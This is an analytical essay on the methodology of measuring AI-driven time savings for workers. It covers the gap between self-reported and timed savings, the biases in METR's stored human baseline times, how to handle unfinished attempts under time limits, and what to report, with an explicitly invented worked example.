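*Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts* (Cambon, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers randomly assigned 147 freelancers to work with or without Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office programs. The participants searched emails and files for information, summarised a meeting and wrote a text. Those with Copilot estimated that it had saved them 36 minutes on average on these tasks, but the measured saving was 12 minutes.

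The Copilot users were therefore right that the tool saved time, but they overestimated the saving by a factor of three. Edelman, Ngwe and Peng report in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity* that the Copilot group was still faster after they adjusted for accuracy and quality, so lower standards are unlikely to explain the measured saving.

### A survey of 25,000 Danish workers

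Much larger surveys rely on similar estimates without timing anyone. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, in late 2024. Of the 115,000 people invited, about 25,000 gave complete responses.

Humlum and Vestergaard first asked respondents to choose from a list of possible benefits of AI chatbots. Those who ticked "Saved time at work" then estimated whether they saved, on average, less than 15 minutes, between 15 minutes and an hour, or more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard report an average saving of 25 minutes per day of use. They combined the answers with how often people used chatbots and estimated that users saved 2.8% of their total work hours. The saving ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not encourage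 chatbot use to 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers did.

An average calculated from such wide bands depends on how many minutes the researcher assigns to each band. Someone in the middle band may have saved 15 minutes or 60. Cambon and colleagues also used bands in a Microsoft survey of 297 early Copilot users, and calculated an average saving of 14 minutes a day by using the lower end of each band. Using the upper ends could nearly double that figure.

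The Danish estimate of 2.8% can be consistent with the savings of more than 15% in many trials, because trials measure savings on tasks chosen for AI, while the survey estimate is a share of all working hours. Chatbot users spent only 2.2% of their hours using the tools. If the assisted work took no other time, it would have taken 5% of their hours without AI, a time ratio of 2.3. If they spent as much time again editing the results, the ratio would be 1.6.

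Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The 2026 revision of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, finds no average effect of chatbot use on earnings or recorded hours, and rules out effects larger than 2%. The reported time savings could still be real, because 85% of users say they put saved time into other job tasks, which would leave their recorded hours unchanged.

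The researchers acknowledge that workers may overestimate the benefits. In the 2025 version, they cite the Copilot experiment and suggest treating the reported savings as an upper bound. If Danish workers overestimated by the same factor of three, the true saving would be about 0.9% of their hours, but nobody has timed their work.

### Minutes saved per day in the British civil service

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a trial with 3,549 British civil servants from October 2024 to March 2025. The evaluators surveyed a comparison group and users, 1,716 of whom replied, and also used interviews and econometric analysis. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the evaluators estimated that Copilot saved users an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine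 tasks. The largest savings were in searching for information and drafting emails.

Small errors in such a figure matter when an organisation multiplies it by thousands of employees. For 3,549 people, saving 19 minutes each a day adds up to about 1,120 hours a day, or roughly 150 full-time jobs. If the true saving were a third of that, it would equal about 50 jobs. The trial also focused on staff in central offices (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*), so the figure may not apply to the department's frontline workers.

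An earlier trial of Copilot with 20,000 employees across 12 British government organisations produced an estimated time saving of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. Microsoft itself notes that those results "reflect self-reported experiences".

A randomised trial of Copilot with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms found more modest savings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who used the tool spent half an hour less per week reading email, or about 6 minutes per working day, and completed documents 12% faster. These results cover only some of the work in the British estimates, so they can't show how much of the 19 or 26 minutes is error.

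### The case for surveys

Surveys can cover work that trials leave out. People can describe everything they did over several weeks, including long or confidential projects that are hard to study in an experiment. Developers who refuse to work without AI can still answer questions about it. Surveys are also cheap, which allowed Humlum and Vestergaard to reach 25,000 people in 11 occupations.

Estimates that are too high can still track change if people always overstate by the same factor. If they always report twice the true time ratio, a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 appears as a rise from 2.4 to 3.0, and both are increases of 25%. Respondents to METR's survey put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. But they gave all three answers at once, so the trend depends on their memory and expectations. METR wants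 to survey the same people again, which would avoid this problem.

The error may change over time, however. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, and METR tentatively suggests this is because they knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate the benefits of AI. If this finding becomes widely known, people could report smaller savings even while the tools improve. Growing use of AI could have the opposite effect if using it makes people overestimate savings more.

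The people who respond can also change from one survey to the next. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so a slightly different mix of enthusiasts and sceptics could move the median.

METR notes that surveys have generally produced higher estimates than field experiments, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is error. Most of the relevant experiments used AI tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better.

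### Getting better answers

The simplest improvement is to ask people for durations and let the researcher calculate the saving. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest also timing the assisted work with a computer, since their participants predicted its duration inaccurately. Before people start, researchers could ask them to forecast how long the task would take without AI. Such forecasts were accurate on average for short tasks, but they may be much less accurate for work that takes days.

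Asking soon after the task reduces forgetting, but it doesn't help people judge how long the work would have taken without AI. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment had done the tasks in the same study, and their estimates of the time saved were still three times the measured saving.

In a time diary, participants answer questions about each task separately, soon after doing it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used one for a week in November 2024. Participants recorded each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they would have expected it to take without the tool. The evaluators analysed 300 diaries covering 1,424 uses.

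The evaluators also asked whether people had used Copilot's output and whether they would normally have done the task at all. If the answer to either question was no, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The correction removes savings on work nobody would otherwise have done, but it assumes that this extra work had no value.

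As a check, the evaluators timed six people doing set tasks with Copilot and five doing them without it. The table compares the minutes saved according to the diaries with those measured in the timed sessions. A minus sign means that Copilot users were slower.

| Task | Diary, uncorrected | Diary, corrected | Timed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 120 | 36 | −4.5 |
| Presentations | 48 | 0 | 7.7 |
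| Summarising research or reports | 96 | 48 | 29 |
| Writing emails | 12 | 12 | 0.2 |

On presentations, the timed sessions and the uncorrected diary figure both show a saving, although the department says that the sessions conflict with the diaries. The uncorrected figure is the fairer comparison because the session times reflect only how long people took. The Copilot users' presentations were also less accurate, which fits with diary writers often not using the output. The sessions and diaries do conflict on data analysis, where the diaries show a large saving but the Copilot users in the sessions were slower and did worse work.

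The diaries recorded a saving of 12 minutes for emails, but the whole timed email task took under 8 minutes. People may have written longer emails in their normal work. The diary also asked for times in hours, which makes small savings hard to report, and some participants entered minutes by mistake. The timed groups were too small to correct the diary figures, and the department treats their results only as supplementary evidence.

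Researchers could calibrate the answers with a larger timed subsample. For durations, they would time a random selection of tasks in the background and compare the recorded and reported times. If people under-report assisted time more than unassisted time, researchers could use the comparison to estimate how much to lower the reported time ratio.

Estimated savings are harder to calibrate because researchers need a randomised comparison to measure the average saving. They can then divide that saving by the average estimate to get a correction factor, which in the Copilot experiment is 12/36, or one third. This factor can be very uncertain. If completion times in a trial of 147 people had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the 95% interval for a measured saving of 12 minutes would run from about 2 to 22 minutes, and the factor would range from about 0.06 to 0.6.

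A correction factor may also be wrong for other tools and tasks. Multiplying by a third could not have corrected the estimates of the developers in METR's study, who reported a saving when their logged times showed a slowdown. Researchers would therefore need to calibrate the factor on the same kind of work that the survey covers, and time that work again when the tools change.

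## Stored human timings used in place of a new unassisted group

Calibrating people's estimates requires a randomised comparison, which needs participants who will work without AI. Becker and colleagues found that many developers are no longer willing to do this. Some researchers therefore propose reusing human timings from before AI tools became so common. METR has a large set of these, collected for a different purpose.

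*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of what AI models can do on their own. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR needed a human time for every task to calculate this measure, and a later study could use those times instead of recruiting an unassisted group.

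### How METR timed people

The 170 tasks come from three collections, and the human times for each have a different origin.

| Collection | Tasks | Length | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 single steps, such as choosing the right file | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff, timed in a purpose-built web app |
| HCAST | 97 software, machine learning and security tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors' successful attempts, or an estimate |
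| RE-Bench | 7 machine learning research tasks | 8 hours | Assigned by the researchers |

The contractors were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST tasks they could not use AI, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. They earned a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than others who tried the same task.

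This pay scheme encouraged people to work quickly, but it also gave them a reason to guess or give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of this when they calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for AI models. It was only about 1.5 hours. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, so one might expect them to succeed about half the time at eight-hour tasks.

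For each HCAST task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. They started with about 460 attempts and kept 286, after removing failures, attempts that broke the rules and attempts at tasks they didn't use. They ignored failures because measuring how the chance of success grows with time would have taken many more attempts, and because a person might fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom or an interruption.

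Anyone who reuses these times has to average the new ones in the same way. Suppose times vary between people by a typical factor of 2.3, so their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.83. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the ordinary mean is exp(0.83²/2) = 1.41 times the geometric mean. A researcher who compared the ordinary mean of new assisted times with a stored geometric mean would then conclude that a tool with no effect lengthens the work by 41%.

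### What disappears with the failed attempts

Averaging only the times from successful attempts makes a task look shorter if slow people are more likely to fail or quit. This is the finishers' problem from the Figma trial, but here it affects the stored human times before anyone has used AI.

The five unassisted people from the first example need 60, 90, 120, 180 and 300 minutes, with a geometric mean of 128 minutes. If the two slowest give up, the stored time is the geometric mean of the other three, 87 minutes. If a new group later does the task with a tool that halves each person's time, and everyone finishes, their geometric mean is 64 minutes. The time ratio is then 1.35 instead of 2.

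The error grows quickly as fewer people succeed. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and only the fastest share p of people succeed, then

stored time = true geometric mean × exp(−σ × φ(z)/p)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The table uses σ = 0.83 and a task with a true geometric mean of four hours.

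| Share who succeed | Stored time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 hours 24 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 15 minutes |

These figures are a worst case because they assume that the slowest people are the ones who fail. If people failed only because of interruptions unrelated to their speed, dropping them would cause no bias. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half the contractors succeeded.

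An outside reanalysis suggests a moderate error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to every task, the stored times would be 22% to 32% too short. The factor of 2.3 used above also comes from this analysis, where it describes the spread between people.

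The same reanalysis found that the rate of AI progress is much less sensitive, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. If all human times are too short by the same percentage, every model's horizon shrinks by that percentage and the doubling time stays the same. But a constant error does not cancel when a researcher divides a stored time by a new assisted time, so the ratio would be too low by the full 22% to 32%.

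ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the stored times for hard tasks come from stronger contractors than the times for easy tasks. A study that reused both sets of times would then understate how much more AI helps with hard tasks than with easy ones.

### Tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions

Some of the stored times are estimates rather than measurements. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, based partly on similar tasks and partly on test runs that had not followed the strict rules. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that in the later, 228-task version of the set, an expert's value replaces the measured time for 29% of tasks, or about 66. People typically made about four attempts at each task, but some tasks had too few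 successes to use.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human times are more often "guesstimated" for the long tasks than for the short ones, and that only 19 of the software tasks had an estimated human time above eight hours. The long tasks are also where a new study would most need real timings.

Expert estimates can be wrong by different amounts for short and long tasks, which can distort a trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with another set of programming problems, for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that set, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. One possible reason is that the annotators underestimated how long METR's contractors would take on the easiest problems.

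Timing people on longer tasks is expensive because one successful attempt at a 24-hour task takes three working days, and METR would need several to calculate an average. Such tasks matter more as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

For projects of several months, the time one person needs may not be a useful measure. Cotra points out that teams usually split such projects into parts and work on them in parallel. A colleague at METR has proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need.

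### Why RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours

On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the highest score they could, for example by making a program run faster or a language model more accurate. Everyone was supposed to use the full eight hours rather than finish as soon as possible, so their working time can't be used to measure how difficult a task was.

Kwa and colleagues assigned each task a time of eight hours and counted an AI model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This avoids the bias from dropping failures, because people with low scores also count towards the average. But eight hours was the length of the session, and a different length would have produced a different threshold.

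The RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, and the researchers warn that the human scores may be too high as a result. If so, someone without AI would need more than eight hours to reach the threshold. For example, if the AI tools available then saved 20% of the time, reaching the same score without them would take ten hours. A person who now reaches it in four hours with a newer model would have a time ratio of 2.5. Dividing the listed eight hours by four gives only 2, because both times come from people using AI.

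### Why stored times can also be too long

Stored times can be too long because the contractors who were timed did not know the code they were working on, and this can outweigh all the errors that make stored times too short. METR gave contractors some real problems from its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

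A contractor's stored time is therefore useless as a baseline for someone working on familiar code. If a maintainer solved the first problem in 5 minutes with a tool that didn't help, dividing the contractor's 81 minutes by 5 would make it look as if the tool had made the work 16 times as fast.

Reading instructions adds time too. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An AI tool may not shorten that part. If a person spends five minutes of a ten-minute task on instructions and still has to read them with AI, they can't finish more than twice as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

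This overhead may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for AI models. Some of the longer tasks in this range may only have longer instructions. On SWAA, METR tried to exclude the overhead by starting the clock only after people had read the general instructions. Its usual software would have added seconds or tens of seconds to tasks that can take less than two seconds.

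The bonuses could also have lengthened some successful attempts. A wrong answer earned no success bonus, so contractors had a reason to recheck a finished solution before submitting it. The speed bonus gave them a reason to submit sooner, and the published averages don't show which effect was stronger.

Rounding can make a stored time too long or too short. RE-Bench assigns eight hours to everyone who worked between seven and nine. An expert estimating an untimed task may choose a round figure such as four hours when the work would take three and a half, which inflates the time ratio by 14%.

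### Comparing today's assisted workers with old timings

One proposal is to give people the old tasks with today's AI tools and divide the stored times by the new ones. Nobody has to work without AI, and the result is in hours of unassisted work, which are easy to understand. A researcher could reuse the same baseline for each new model.

The ratio has two parts:

stored time / assisted time = (unassisted time today / assisted time) × (stored time / unassisted time today)

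A randomised trial run now would measure the first part. The second part shows how much unassisted work has changed since METR collected the timings.

*Cyborg evals*, a 2026 essay, argues that this change is large. It compares programmers with steel. Steel made after the atomic tests of the mid-twentieth century contains traces of radioactive material, so some instruments need older steel. Similarly, timings of unassisted work may need programmers who haven't grown used to AI. The essay describes a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20, but cites no data for these figures.

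If the figures were right and people with AI needed four hours, the stored timing would give a ratio of 2 and a new unassisted group would give 5. Both ratios would be correct, but they measure different things. The ratio of 2 compares today's assisted programmers with those who worked before AI was widespread, which is relevant to how much more software an industry can produce. The ratio of 5 shows how much today's programmers would slow down if they lost the tool.

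A study that reuses stored timings can't randomly assign people to work with or without AI, because the two groups worked in different years. METR's contractors, who produced the stored timings, may have been more or less skilled than the people a new study recruits. Having the contractors repeat the tasks with AI wouldn't solve this, because they already know the solutions. A new study would also need the same pay, stopping rules and scoring. If it paid by the hour with no speed bonus, for example, people might work more slowly and AI would look less useful.

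A study could check part of this by asking a small unassisted group to do a random selection of the old tasks. If they took 20% longer than the stored times, the researcher would have an estimate of the second part of the formula. But people who still agree to work without AI may be unusually good at it, which would make the change look too small.

Having few successes per task matters less when a study averages over many tasks. With two successes per task and the spread assumed above, a single stored time could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Averaged over 50 tasks, the random error falls to about 15% or 20% in either direction. Using more tasks doesn't reduce a bias that affects them all, such as the missing failures or the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code.

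The tasks have also become less suitable. Published tasks may be in a model's training data, a risk METR tries to limit by keeping most of its tasks private. More importantly, models can now do many of the tasks without human help. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. If a person only has to paste in the instructions and wait, the result mostly measures the model.

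Researchers who want to use newer and larger tasks have no stored timings for them and may rely on judgement instead. *Cyborg evals* cites Paul Biggar, who used an AI agent to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, in one or two weeks. Biggar says it would have taken at least two years without AI. That would make the work about 50 to 100 times faster, but the two years are his own estimate, since he did not also write the compiler without AI.

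### Comparing people who use successive models

The other proposal needs no unassisted time. *Cyborg evals* recommends comparing people who use the current AI model with people who use the next one, and calls the combination of person and AI a cyborg. METR's pilot made this comparison with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. METR randomly assigned the models to people working on the same task, so differences between years can't explain the ratio of 1.8.

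The METR pilot also shows how old timings could be useful. Its task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, matches the description of a RE-Bench task. If the script, computers and scoring are the same, researchers could add the older scores as a third group. People in that group were also allowed to use AI, so comparing the groups would show progress since earlier tools.

A comparison of two models can show improvement even when both slow people down. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand, 120 with the older model and 100 with the newer one. People work 1.2 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, but they would still finish sooner by hand.

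Practice can also distort the comparison. People who have used the older model for months know how to prompt it and which mistakes to look for. If they get the newer model on the day of the experiment, they may not yet use it well, which would make the measured gain too small. Researchers could give everyone a few days of practice with the assigned model, but the experiment still requires both models to be available. GPT-3, for example, was no longer available in its original form when Kwa and colleagues measured time horizons.

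The choice of tasks probably biases the result upwards. AI companies have good reason to train their next model on work that programmers do now, particularly if a computer can check the answers, so these tasks will show a larger gain than average work. Once the new model can do them easily, programmers spend their time on other things, and the next comparison needs new tasks. Researchers therefore can't simply multiply the ratios from several model generations.

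If a model needs almost no help, a ratio of active human time becomes hard to interpret. Suppose people need two hours of active time with one model, five minutes with the next and one minute with a third. The ratios between successive models are 24 and 5, although moving from the second model to the third saves only four minutes. Measuring the score after a fixed time, as RE-Bench does, avoids this problem as long as there is room for higher scores. For this reason, *Cyborg evals* favours tasks with a wide range of possible results, such as optimising a program or running a simulated business.

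The essay also suggests comparing people who use a model with the same model working alone, which would show what the person adds. According to the essay, chess players working with a computer beat the computer alone from 2005 to 2007 but had no advantage from 2017 onwards. In software, it is harder to define "working alone" because somebody has to set up the AI. Anthropic had a team of agents write a C compiler mostly unattended, but an engineer first built the software that ran them. A fair comparison would have to count that engineer's hours.

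## What published guidance recommends

Timings are only useful if researchers recorded what happened to the people who failed, gave up or took breaks. Guidance written since 2025 for human studies of AI includes useful advice on logging time and reporting how long people had, but little on how to handle people who don't finish. Researchers have to take that advice from usability testing and clinical trials.

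### Reporting how long people had

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The paper first appeared in March as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and was revised in May. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. One interviewee complained that AI companies' published reports on their models often leave out how a study worked: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

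*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard, already requires this information for a related kind of study. It sets out 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting how AI models perform on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. One criterion covers human baselines, the scores of people who take the same test as the model. A company gets half a point for stating how much time people had and which resources they could use. For the full point, it must also describe how it motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question.

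McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a human baseline in which 15 experts had eight hours for a test. Questions took 7.5 minutes on average, and one person with technical problems got an extra hour. The example doesn't include how many of the 15 ran out of time, and the baseline criteria don't require that number. If unanswered questions count as wrong, a short limit lowers the human score and makes the AI model look better by comparison. The limit in the example came from a pilot with three other experts, which is weak evidence that eight hours is enough. Even if 30% of experts needed more time, all three would finish within the limit in about a third of such pilots.

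McCaslin and colleagues cite *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) on how much time to allow. Wei and colleagues developed a checklist for human baselines from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They used it to review 115 baselines and concluded that researchers do not run or document them carefully enough. In another audit, *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images, of which 49 included a human baseline and only one of those 49 stated a time limit.

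### Recording time and analysing everyone

The most detailed advice on timekeeping is in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Its 33 guidelines combine established practice from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. Several bear directly on timed comparisons:

- Log when each task starts and ends, and separate active from idle time.
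- Pilot the whole procedure, including the timing system, and check that the task is neither too easy nor too hard to show a difference.
- Choose one main outcome before the experiment begins.
- Analyse people in the arm to which they were assigned, whether or not they used the AI tool.
- Track how many people drop out of each arm, and flag suspiciously fast completions.
- Test whether the result depends on how the analysis handles missing data.

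None of the 33 guidelines explains how to set a time limit or how to analyse a completion time known only to exceed it. The rule that comes closest is to analyse people in the arm they were assigned to. It is meant for people who don't use the tool as intended, but if applied to unfinished attempts, it would also rule out comparing only the people who finished as the main result.

The guideline on missing data could mislead a researcher who applied it to unfinished attempts, whose times are only partly missing. Replacing those times with the average of the others would treat the slowest people as average and give the same mean as dropping them.

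Paskov and colleagues list nine challenges and nine solutions, none of which concerns time limits, unfinished attempts or timekeeping. They asked interviewees how many participants had dropped out of their studies, but don't summarise the answers. Two of the solutions would help indirectly. Researchers can reweight the remaining participants to account for those who left, and measure progress on parts of a task so that someone who runs out of time still contributes a result.

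In an appendix based on interviews with people who have run uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice on how to run them. They recommend piloting and warn that effects over days may differ from effects over months, but they don't cover unfinished attempts either. These gaps probably exist partly because many of the studies behind this guidance test whether AI helps people do something dangerous at all, and speed matters less for that purpose than it does to an employer.

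### What older fields add

Researchers who test programming tools have faced these problems for longer than those who study AI assistance. *A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (LaToza, 2017) summarises a guide LaToza wrote with Andrew Ko and Margaret Burnett, for which they reviewed 1,701 articles. The experiments they found had a median of 18 people per arm, so three unfinished attempts would be a sixth of an arm. They warn that remote participants may leave a task for a while, so researchers need to monitor activity.

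Ko, LaToza and Burnett also point out that it can be useful for some participants to fail, whereas the Google trial used a task that nearly everyone could finish. Researchers therefore have to decide before choosing a task whether the main outcome is completion or time.

*Average Task Times in Usability Tests* (Sauro and Lewis, 2010) examines which average to report, using simulations with data from 61 tasks that many people had done. In these simulations, the geometric mean estimated the population median with 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median did. But calculating a geometric mean requires a time for every person, so the median is easier to use when some attempts are unfinished.

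Usability testers usually leave out the times of people who fail. One shortcut partly corrects for this by dividing the finishers' geometric mean time by the completion rate, provided the rate is above 60%. If finishers have a geometric mean of 49 minutes and 70% of people finish, the estimated median is 49/0.7 = 70 minutes. Readers can use this shortcut when a paper publishes only averages and completion rates.

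The practice of defining in advance what a study estimates when something cuts an outcome off comes from clinical trials. For example, a trial might measure pain after six months, but some patients might switch to a stronger drug after three. The researchers have to decide beforehand whether to estimate patients' pain regardless of switching, or the pain they would have had if nobody had switched. These two quantities, called estimands, can differ for the same patients. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* applies this approach to online therapies. McCaslin and colleagues refer researchers planning uplift studies to the ICH's guidance on statistics for clinical trials, among other sources.

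When a task has a time limit, researchers can estimate the result within the limit, the time people would have needed without one, or the time the tool saves people who would finish within the limit with or without it. All three are legitimate, so readers need to know which one the researchers chose beforehand.

### The remedies in the order of a study

Together with the problems in the studies above, this advice suggests seven steps.

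1. Pilot the unassisted arm to set the limit, because that arm is likely to lose more people. A small pilot can easily mislead. If 30% of people can't finish within the proposed limit, at least nine of ten pilot participants will still finish about 15% of the time. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of people can finish, a researcher would need 29 pilot participants who all do so. Few pilots are that large, so it is safer to set the limit well above the slowest pilot time.

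2. Define finishing, giving up and stopping. An automated test, or a grader who doesn't know which arm the work came from, should decide whether an attempt is finished. People who give up should say so explicitly, for instance by pressing a button and choosing a reason. The researchers should also decide beforehand what happens after a crash or a phone call, and whether people get the lost time back.

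3. Choose the estimate in advance, and register how it treats each way an attempt can end. The median suits a study that expects well over half of each arm to finish and wants to describe a typical person. The restricted mean suits one that cares about hours, and the completion rate suits one whose limit resembles a real deadline.

4. Log time automatically and let people mark their breaks as they happen. Researchers should decide whether time spent waiting for the tool counts, and keep the original timestamps alongside any corrected times. If they have to rely on self-reported durations, they should time a random subsample to calibrate them.

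5. Report for each arm how many people finished, gave up, reached the limit or stopped for another reason. This takes one sentence and lets readers judge how far unfinished attempts could change the result.

6. Publish individual times, with one row per attempt giving the arm, the duration and how the attempt ended. If people did several tasks, the data also need a code for the person and the task. Readers can then calculate whichever average they need.

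7. Run sensitivity checks. The most useful ones change the assumed length of the unfinished attempts, the treatment of people who gave up and the treatment of breaks.

### An invented study and its results paragraph

Suppose a study assigns 40 people to each arm and stops everyone after 90 minutes, leaving 12 unassisted and 3 assisted attempts unfinished. The tool divides every person's time by 1.74, and the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. The researchers don't know the tool's true effect or how the times are distributed, but we can compare their estimates with the true values.

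The finishers average 53 minutes without the tool and 39 with it, a time ratio of 1.36. Counting unfinished attempts as 90 minutes gives

unassisted: (28 × 53 + 12 × 90)/40 = 64 minutes

assisted: (37 × 39 + 3 × 90)/40 = 43 minutes

and a ratio of 1.50. The medians are 66 and 38 minutes, which gives the true ratio of 1.74. In real data the median would not match the true ratio so exactly, because of sampling error.

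*Principles and Guidelines* includes a template for stating a result, with places for the population, the task, the comparison and the study period. A timed comparison also needs the limit and the number of unfinished attempts in each arm. The researchers could publish this:

> Eighty programmers took part, 40 in each arm, and had up to 90 minutes, not counting breaks. With the tool, 37 finished, two reached the limit and one gave up. Without it, 28 finished, ten reached the limit and two gave up. The difference in completion was 22.5 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 39). The main outcome, chosen before the study, was the restricted mean time, which counts every unfinished attempt as 90 minutes. It was 43 minutes with the tool and 64 without, a difference of 21 minutes (11 to 31). The median time was 38 minutes with the tool and 66 without, a ratio of 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4). Finishers averaged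 39 minutes with the tool and 53 without, but the finishers in the two arms may differ in skill. Using the minutes actually worked by the three people who gave up, instead of 90, changes the main difference from 21 to 20 minutes. Nobody knows how long the 15 unfinished attempts would have taken, so these results do not include an average completion time. The individual times are public.

Readers, journalists and the tool's maker might draw various conclusions from this paragraph. The data support only some of them:

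| Statement | Supported? |
|---|---|
| More people finish within 90 minutes with the tool. | Yes, although the evidence is moderate (p = 0.02). |
| Within the first 90 minutes, the tool saves 21 minutes per person on average. | Yes. |
| The median time is about 42% shorter with the tool. | Yes, with a wide interval. |
| People who can do the task anyway save 14 minutes. | No. The finishers in the two arms are different groups. |
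| The task takes a third less time with the tool. | No. This is true only of the time within the limit. |
| The tool reduces the total hours needed to complete the work. | Only with an assumption about the unfinished attempts. |
| The tool helps everybody. | No. It may have slowed some people down. |

The difference in completion has a p-value of 0.02, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. By that standard, the difference in completion is only suggestive, while the difference in restricted mean time passes easily.

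For the fourth statement, if we assume the tool never prevents anyone from finishing, trimming bounds give a saving of 7 to 23 minutes for people who would finish with or without the tool.

The statement about total hours is true in this example, but the researchers couldn't know that from their data. The total hours in the two arms would be equal if all 12 unfinished unassisted attempts had needed only one more minute and the three unfinished assisted attempts had needed about 6.3 hours each. That would be surprising, but it could happen if the tool occasionally leads people into a mistake that takes hours to find. If all 15 unfinished attempts had needed 180 minutes instead, the ratio of ordinary means would be 1.84.

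### What the precautions cost

A longer limit would leave fewer attempts unfinished but cost more. For 90% of the unassisted arm to finish, the limit in the invented study would have to be about 142 minutes. If the researchers book and pay for full sessions, the 120 hours that covered 80 people would cover only about 50. With 25 people per arm instead of 40, random error would grow by about a quarter. If they pay only for the time people work, the longer limit would cost much less, because most people finish early and total working time would rise by only about 11%.

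Longer sessions also tire people, which can bias the comparison. People working without AI take longer, so more of them get tired enough to slow down. Part of the measured time saving would then come from avoiding fatigue. That is a real benefit if people normally do the task in one sitting, but not if they normally spread it over two days.

A time limit that many people fail to meet can also upset participants. After one of Ko's studies, a participant complained to the ethics committee that the task had made her feel like even more of a failure with computers. Researchers who choose a hard task so that completion rates can differ should tell participants beforehand that many people don't finish.

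Recording intrudes on privacy, particularly if it captures the screen or every keystroke. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends telling people about the logging and letting them consent separately to different uses of their data. Researchers should ask for consent before random assignment, so that refusals can't make the groups differ. People who dislike being recorded may then stay out of the study, however.

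Researchers can often collect less data. A log of when someone started, paused, finished and was active shows how long they worked without revealing what they typed. Publishing individual times carries a smaller risk, but in a study at one company, a duration listed with a job title and years of experience could identify a slow colleague. The researchers can omit the job title and experience, because every calculation in the invented study needs only the arm, the duration and how the attempt ended.
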